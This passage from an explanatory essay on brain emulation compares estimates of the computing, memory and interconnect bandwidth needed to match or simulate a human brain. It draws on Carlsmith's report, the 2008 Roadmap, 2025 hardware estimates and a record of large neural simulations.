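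### Scaling up from vision

Carlsmith's functional method, like Moravec's, takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already do and scales up the computing required to the whole brain. He notes that the retina does more than Moravec assumed, including anticipating motion, adapting to changes in light and signalling when an expected flash fails to appear. Two neural networks trained to predict the firing of ganglion cells imply far more computing, about 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole retina. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, mass, energy use or synapses. Scaling up by these factors gives 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain from Moravec's figure and 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s from the networks.

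Carlsmith treats the higher range as weak evidence, partly because it depends on how many cells can share a network. One of the two networks needs 2×10^10 FLOP/s to predict a single ganglion cell, but only about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell if 2,500 cells share its early layers. The salamander data behind that network also may not apply to humans.

Carlsmith's other functional estimate uses EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts images into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person. It takes 10^9 FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. In his middle case, he multiplies this by 100 to allow for the program's failures on unfamiliar images. He then supposes that the result matches 1 per cent of the visual cortex's capacity, or between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent of the brain's. That gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain.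 Other assumptions widen the range to between 10^13 and 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith is even less confident in these figures than in the mechanistic ones. The visual cortex does much besides naming objects. He asks "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" and wonders whether the comparison makes sense at all.

### Landauer's principle

The limit method looks for a ceiling in physics. A computer erases a bit when it resets it in such a way that nobody could work out the earlier value from what remains. According to Landauer's principle, each erasure must release a minimum amount of energy into the surroundings:

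E = k × T × ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. The reason is that erasing a bit reduces the number of states the memory could be in, and the second law of thermodynamics requires at least as large an increase elsewhere. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the minimum is about 3×10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

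20 ÷ (3×10^-21) ≈ 7×10^21 bits per second.

An 8-bit FLOP turns two 8-bit numbers into one and so erases at least eight bits, which would lower the ceiling to about 10^21 FLOP/s. Current digital multiplier designs erase about 500 bits per 8-bit multiplication, which would lower it to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith says that none of these is a strict limit on the computing needed to match the brain. In theory, a machine can perform any computation with very few erasures by keeping enough information to run each step backwards. The argument works only if a useful operation in the brain usually erases at least one bit and one FLOP is enough to reproduce it. Several physicists he consulted thought both were true, and the brain's inefficiency supports them, since a single spike in the cortex releases more than 10^10 times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit. He therefore thinks it very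 unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7×10^21 FLOP/s.

This reasoning does not apply to emulation. Simulating molecular motion can take enormous numbers of FLOP even when the motion erases no information, which is how the Roadmap's estimate can reach 10^43 FLOP/s for a brain that runs on 20 watts.

### Traversed edges per second

Carlsmith explored his communication method only briefly. The main example comes from AI Impacts and uses a benchmark called traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how fast a computer searches a large random network by following the links between its points. If neurons are the points and synapses the links, each spike crossing a synapse counts as one traversal, and the brain performs at 1.8×10^13 to 6.4×10^14 TEPS. Eight leading supercomputers delivered 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS. Applying that ratio to the brain gives roughly 10^16 to 3×10^17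 FLOP/s.

The calculation assumes that evolution produced the same balance between computing and communication as computer designers did, though the designers faced different constraints. It also uses the mechanistic method's count of spikes and synapses, so any error in that count affects both estimates. Carlsmith gives it little weight.

### His conclusions, and what AI systems add

Carlsmith concludes that, given the right software, 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10 per cent.

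Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts. He did not choose them to be representative, and he thinks the selection probably favoured people sympathetic to low estimates. He assumes there is enough memory and bandwidth to keep every processor busy, so his figures cannot be used to judge whether a particular computer would be adequate.

AI systems can now do the programming and competition mathematics among Carlsmith's example tasks. It is hard to say how many FLOP/s this takes, because developers generally do not publish the size of their strongest models. A language model performs about two FLOP per active parameter (a number it uses in the calculation) for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. A model with 10^11 active parameters that produced 100 tokens a second would need 2×10^13 FLOP/s, and a thousand copies working together would need 2×10^16.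 Both figures fall within the mechanistic range. This gives some support to Carlsmith's view of those tasks, but he was asking about everything a brain can do, and the figures do not show how much computing power emulating a brain would need.

### From 10^19 to 10^15

For the same 10^15 synapses, the two reports calculate as follows:

- Level 4, corrected: 10^15 synapses × 1,000 time-steps per second × 10 operations = 10^19 FLOP/s.
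- Carlsmith's simple model: 10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 1 operation = 10^15 FLOP/s.

Counting spikes instead of time-steps lowers the estimate by a factor of 1,000, and using a simpler synapse lowers it by another factor of ten. The bottom of Carlsmith's range is a further 100 times lower because it is based on a tenth as many synapses and a tenth as many spikes.

Whether the factor of 1,000 is a real saving depends on the program. The time-driven formula from the 2007 review of simulators, by Romain Brette and colleagues, already makes that saving. With Izhikevich's 13 operations per neuron per millisecond and one operation per spike, it gives

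1.3×10^15 for the neurons + 10^15 for the synapses = 2.3×10^15 FLOP/s.

The neurons now cost slightly more than the synapses. For a fully event-driven program, Brette and colleagues put the cost at

(c_U + c_S + c_Q) × F × N × p,

where c_S is the cost of predicting a neuron's next spike and c_Q the cost of managing the queue of events. The other symbols have the same meanings as before. If c_S and c_Q are each 10 operations, the total is 3.3×10^16 FLOP/s, which is fourteen times more than the time-driven program. The reason is that a neuron with 10,000 synapses, each receiving one spike a second, gets ten spikes every millisecond and would need an update for each. With 1,000 synapses per neuron and 0.1 spikes per second, the event-driven program would win, at 3.3×10^14 against 1.3×10^15.

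The saving at the synapses disappears quickly if some of them need updating between spikes. If one synapse in 10,000 needed ten operations at every step, those synapses alone would take 10^11 × 10 × 1,000 = 10^15 FLOP/s, as much as all the others combined. If one in ten did, the total would be back to 10^18 FLOP/s.

The remaining factor of ten depends on biology. One operation per spike is too few to model the changes in synaptic strength that an emulation needs. At 10 to 100 FLOP per spike, still within Carlsmith's range, a level 4 emulation with 10^15 synapses would take 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

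### How much computing is in one neuron?

All of these lower figures assume that a fairly simple formula can predict when a neuron will fire. The best evidence against this is a 2020 study by David Beniaguev and colleagues, which Carlsmith discusses at length. They trained artificial neural networks to imitate a detailed computer model of one large neuron from the cortex, predicting its spikes to the millisecond from the input at 1,278 synapses. They needed a seven-layer network, which takes about 2×10^10 FLOP/s to run. Running one for each of 10^11 neurons would take about 2×10^21 FLOP/s.

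Much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, whose effect on the cell depends on the local voltage. When the researchers removed the NMDA currents from the detailed model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

Carlsmith takes the result seriously but does not give it much weight on its own. Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network might be enough, and the brain's tasks may not require matching every spike and voltage. The size of the network also does not show that a neuron needs more computing than level 5 allows. By Izhikevich's count, solving the Hodgkin-Huxley equations for 10,000 compartments takes 1.2×10^7 FLOP per millisecond of activity, somewhat less than the network's 2×10^7.

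Models that need less computation can capture much of what dendrites do. In a 2003 study that Carlsmith cites, a two-layer network explained 94 per cent of the variation in the output of a detailed neuron model, compared with 82 per cent for a single-layer network. In his example of a neuron with 1,000 inputs, treating the neuron as a point takes 1,010 FLOP per update, and dividing the inputs among ten dendritic branches raises this only to 1,120. The extra 110 FLOP matter more if the program has to compute them every millisecond, whether or not spikes arrive, because they would then come to about 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

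*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that matches the behaviour of Beniaguev's neuron with fewer than 10,000 trainable parameters, where the original network had millions. At two FLOP per parameter per millisecond, 10^11 such neurons would need at most about 2×10^18 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the 2020 figure. The model reproduces the timing of the cell's spikes without representing its ion channels or the voltages along its dendrites, so it might be adequate for a level 4 emulation but not for level 5.

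## Memory traffic, communication and the record of large simulations

The processing estimates so far assume that data is always available when the processor needs it. In practice, memory chips deliver data at a limited rate, and a model too large for one processor's memory also has to send spikes between processors. Sandberg and Bostrom list bandwidth among an emulation's requirements and warn that communication between processors is a major bottleneck, but their level-by-level tables cover only storage and processing.

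Their appendix of earlier estimates does contain one bandwidth figure, from John Fiala. He assumed 10^14 synapses, each described by 16 bytes and updated every 10 milliseconds. The printed total is 256,000 TB/s, but these inputs give

10^14 × 16 × 100 = 1.6×10^17 bytes per second,

or 160,000 TB/s. Level 4 has ten times as many synapses, half as many bytes for each and ten times as many steps per second, so the same calculation gives 8×10^18 bytes per second.

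Memory speed has improved much more slowly than memory price. Sandberg and Bostrom found that access speed took 18.9 years to grow tenfold, while memory per dollar took 4.8 years. At those rates, the same money would buy almost 9,000 times as much memory by the time access was ten times as fast.

Zanichelli and colleagues give newer figures for this gap, which engineers call the memory wall. Every two years, peak processing speed has grown about 3-fold, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and interconnect bandwidth 1.4-fold. Over 20 years, that multiplies processing speed by 59,000, memory bandwidth by 110 and interconnect bandwidth by 29. Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than processing speed. The American supercomputer El Capitan has 42,400 times the processing speed that Japan's Earth Simulator had in 2004, but only 540 times the memory. El Capitan's 5,400 TB of memory would hold about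 two thirds of the Roadmap's level 4 model.

### Processors needed for a level 4 emulation

Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, a graphics processing unit (GPU) designed for AI, has 288 GB of memory. Nvidia rates it at about 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth and about 2.5×10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or 8×10^13 in 32-bit. The table shows how many of these GPUs a level 4 emulation would need to run in real time, assuming the Roadmap's 8×10^15 bytes of memory and an average of one spike per neuron per second.

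| Synapses updated | For 16-bit arithmetic | For 32-bit arithmetic | To hold the model | To read the synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them, every millisecond | 4,000 | 125,000 | 28,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Only those receiving a spike | 5 | 140 | 28,000 | 1,000 |

If the program updates every synapse at every step, memory traffic is by far the tightest limit. A Blackwell Ultra takes 36 milliseconds to read through its own memory once, but each step must finish in one millisecond for the model to run in real time. A computer with just enough GPUs to hold the model would therefore run 36 times slower than real time. The same would be true for a mouse brain on a proportionally smaller computer. To run in real time, each GPU could hold only 8 GB of data. Writing the updated states back would increase memory traffic by as much as 50%.

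If the program reads a synapse only when a spike arrives, the traffic falls to 8×10^15 bytes per second and memory capacity becomes the limit. The estimate of 1,000 GPUs for this traffic is optimistic for two reasons. Many learning rules also adjust a synapse when the receiving neuron fires, which doubles the number of reads. GPUs also fetch memory in blocks of 32 bytes or more, so reading scattered 8-byte entries could multiply the traffic by four to eight. Together, these effects could raise the requirement to 16,000 GPUs, which is still fewer than are needed to hold the model. If neurons averaged two spikes per second, traffic would become the limit instead, but the brain's energy supply makes such a high average unlikely.

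The amount of memory needed depends mostly on the number of synapses. An online essay, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, assumes 170 trillion synapses at about 100 bits each. That comes to roughly 2,000 TB, which would fit in the memory of about 7,400 GPUs.

### Spikes between processors

A neuron's targets may be spread over many processors. At one spike per second, 10^11 neurons produce 10^11 spikes per second, and an 8-byte message is long enough to identify the neuron and the time. The total traffic lies between two bounds:

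- Sending each spike once takes 8×10^11 bytes per second, or about 30 MB/s for each of 28,000 GPUs.
- Sending a separate copy to each of 10,000 targets takes 8×10^15 bytes per second, or about 290 GB/s for each GPU.

Each Blackwell Ultra GPU in Nvidia's servers has a network link of about 100 GB/s, plus faster links to the other GPUs in the same rack. Traffic at the lower bound would use very little of the network link's capacity, while traffic at the upper bound would need almost three times that capacity.

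The lower bound counts only what the GPUs send. If the network copied every spike to every GPU, each GPU would have to receive all 8×10^11 bytes per second, eight times what its link can carry. A better scheme sends one copy of each spike to each GPU that holds any of its targets. If the wiring were random, 10,000 targets would fall on about 8,400 different GPUs, so this would save only 16 per cent compared with sending a copy for every target. Real neurons make many of their connections nearby, so placing neighbours on the same GPU would save much more. How much more depends on the wiring diagram, which is why Zanichelli and colleagues leave interconnect speed out of their chart of hardware requirements.

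Messages must also arrive on time. With random wiring and an exchange every millisecond, each GPU would send a packet of about 9 kilobytes to every other GPU, or 28 million packets a second. The fixed delay per packet could take up much of the time on even a fast link. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Cremonesi and colleagues, which identified memory bandwidth and the delay between processors as key bottlenecks for every type of neuron model it covered. These bottlenecks were worst in large networks with many synapses per neuron.

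### The 2025 hardware estimates

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the hardware needed for two kinds of model:

- The simpler one has integrate-and-fire neurons, and synapses whose effect rises and fades after each spike.
- The more complex one has Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with five compartments each, and synapses that also weaken or strengthen briefly with use.

Both leave out long-term learning, glia and neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons respond). Some detailed models divide each neuron into hundreds of compartments and would need proportionally more computing than the more complex of these two.

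They assume 16-bit arithmetic and 32-bit storage, and estimate that each neuron in a mouse model needs 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes. A mouse has 70 million neurons, so the whole model needs about 10^14 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 TB. A single Blackwell Ultra is fast enough, but holding the model in memory would take four to seven of them. A model of a worm or a fruit fly fits on one GPU. Even at the mouse's per-neuron figures, the fly's 140,000 neurons would need only 2 to 4 GB and less than 10^12 FLOP/s, and the worm's 300 neurons would need under 10 megabytes.

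The project's web summary (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*) puts the processing requirement for a mouse brain at 5×10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s, 50 to 100 times the figure above, with the same 1 to 2 TB of memory. For a human brain, it gives about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1,000 to 3,000 TB.

The two mouse figures are probably for different programs. At the project's own synapse density, a mouse neuron has about 3,200 synapses. Updating each of them 10,000 times a second, at two to five operations per update, gives roughly the higher figure. The lower figure is closer to the processing needed for the neurons alone, which makes up most of the total when synapses are updated only as spikes arrive. In the full report, Zanichelli and colleagues find that updating synapses this way cuts the processing by several orders of magnitude, even if the neurons are still updated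 at every step. Few GPU brain simulators support this method so far.

The memory estimates are easier to reconcile with the Roadmap's. For the mouse, 1 to 2 TB for about 2×10^11 synapses is 5 to 10 bytes per synapse, close to the Roadmap's 8. The human estimate is lower than the Roadmap's 8,000 TB mainly because it is based on fewer synapses.

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth, rather than processing speed, now limit simulations of mammalian brains. Maximilian Schons, who led the project, uses its estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* to calculate that, with the simplest neuron models, simulating a mouse brain would take about 20 GPUs and a human brain about 20,000. He adds that the GPUs in a human brain simulation would spend most of their time moving data.

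These GPU counts would be too low for real-time speed in a program that updates everything at each step. The mouse model takes up 50 to 100 GB on each of 20 GPUs, and a Blackwell Ultra takes 6 to 12 milliseconds to read that much memory. With steps of a tenth of a millisecond, the simulation would run 60 to 125 times slower than real time. Reaching real time would take between 1,250 and 2,500 GPUs.

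Neuromorphic computers avoid much of this traffic by keeping each group of model neurons next to the memory for its synapses and sending data only when a neuron fires, but their capacity is limited. Intel's Hala Point, at Sandia National Laboratories, has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, or only about 110 synapses per neuron. It would take 87 such machines to provide 10^11 neurons, but about 7,800 to provide 10^15 synapses.

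### The largest simulations

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought that even early emulations would probably run close to real time. The large simulations in this table all ran much slower.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Hardware | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 10^11 | almost 10^15, not stored | Single point | 27 processors | 4.3 million |
| Blue Gene, 2005 | 2.2×10^7 | 1.1×10^10 | Hodgkin-Huxley, 6 compartments | 1.15×10^13 FLOP/s | 5,900 |
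| Digital Twin Brain, 2024 | 8.6×10^10 | 5×10^13 | Single point | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |

Eugene Izhikevich's simulation had as many neurons as the Roadmap's estimate for the human brain and nearly as many synapses. It took 50 days to simulate one second. The connections would have filled thousands of terabytes, more than his small cluster could store, so the program regenerated them whenever it needed them. This is possible when a formula determines the wiring. A random-number generator always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, so a program can recreate a neuron's connections from the neuron's number alone.

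An emulation of a particular person's brain has to store the wiring rather than generate it from a formula, because no short formula produces that person's connections. It also has to store the synaptic strengths that learning has changed, since the original formula no longer gives the right values.

Sandberg and Bostrom describe the Blue Gene simulation as the largest Hodgkin-Huxley network of its time, and it provides a rough check on their level 5 estimate. At the computer's rated speed, the simulation used about 6 million operations per synapse for each simulated second. That is about six times the corrected level 5 figure of 1 million, which counts one compartment per synapse. Part of the difference may be time the processors spent waiting for data, since programs rarely reach a computer's rated speed.

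The Digital Twin Brain comes closest to human scale among simulations that ran for more than a moment. Jianfeng Feng and his colleagues at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons and took about ten hours to cover about five minutes of brain time. To make the model fit, they gave cortical neurons about 1,000 synapses each, with an average of about 600 across the whole brain. The true average is uncertain. Schons guesses about 2,000 in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, but another of his essays implies 3,000 to 6,000, and the Roadmap assumes 10,000.

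Memory was probably one reason for the reduction. The GPUs had 16 GB each, or 224 TB in all. If the whole model was in GPU memory, each synapse had at most 4.5 bytes, about half the Roadmap's allowance. Even at 4.5 bytes each, 10^15 synapses would have needed 20 times as many GPUs.

Schons attributes the slow speed mainly to communication, with GPUs waiting for spikes from one another. A rough calculation supports this. Even if every neuron had fired 30 times a second, the highest rate in the model, each GPU at the speeds achieved would have needed to read only 7 to 13 GB/s of data for the synapses receiving spikes. GPU memory can supply hundreds of gigabytes per second, so reading synapses is unlikely to have limited the simulation's speed.

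Other teams have simulated large parts of a brain. Schons mentions a 2021 Japanese model of the human cerebellum that had 68 billion neurons. In 2025 researchers at the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions ran a model of the whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. The model had 9 million neurons, each divided into compartments, and 26 billion synapses, or about 2,900 per neuron.

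### Large networks without a brain's wiring

None of the human-scale simulations used a wiring diagram scanned from a human brain, because nobody has made one. The largest human sample imaged in enough detail to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, containing roughly 16,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that people have fully checked the tracing of only 104 of these. Izhikevich generated his connections by rule. The Fudan team inferred theirs from an MRI scan of Feng's own brain, which is far too coarse to show individual neurons. These simulations are good evidence of the computing resources a large network needs, but they cannot test whether a model reproduces a particular brain.

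The Fudan team compared its model with Feng's brain by converting the model's spikes into the signals that a functional MRI scanner would record. These correlated moderately with his real scans. Schons did not find this surprising, given the model's size and how little test data there was. Each point in such a scan also averages over tens of thousands of neurons, so many different wiring diagrams could produce a similar match.

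The fruit fly provides a better test on much smaller hardware. In 2024 a team led by Philip Shiu published a model of more than 127,000 neurons based on the fly's connectome. When they stimulated its taste neurons with simulated sugar, the resulting activity agreed reasonably well with recordings from real flies. The model also predicted activity in grooming circuits. But most of its neurons stayed silent, and it could not learn.

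Hardware stopped being an obstacle to emulating the worm decades ago. Schons estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons, and the worm has only about 300. Researchers have had a map of its wiring since 1986 but still have no convincing emulation. Schons attributes this to a lack of the recordings needed to set each neuron's parameters. The best recordings cover only about half of the worm's neurons and come from animals held still.
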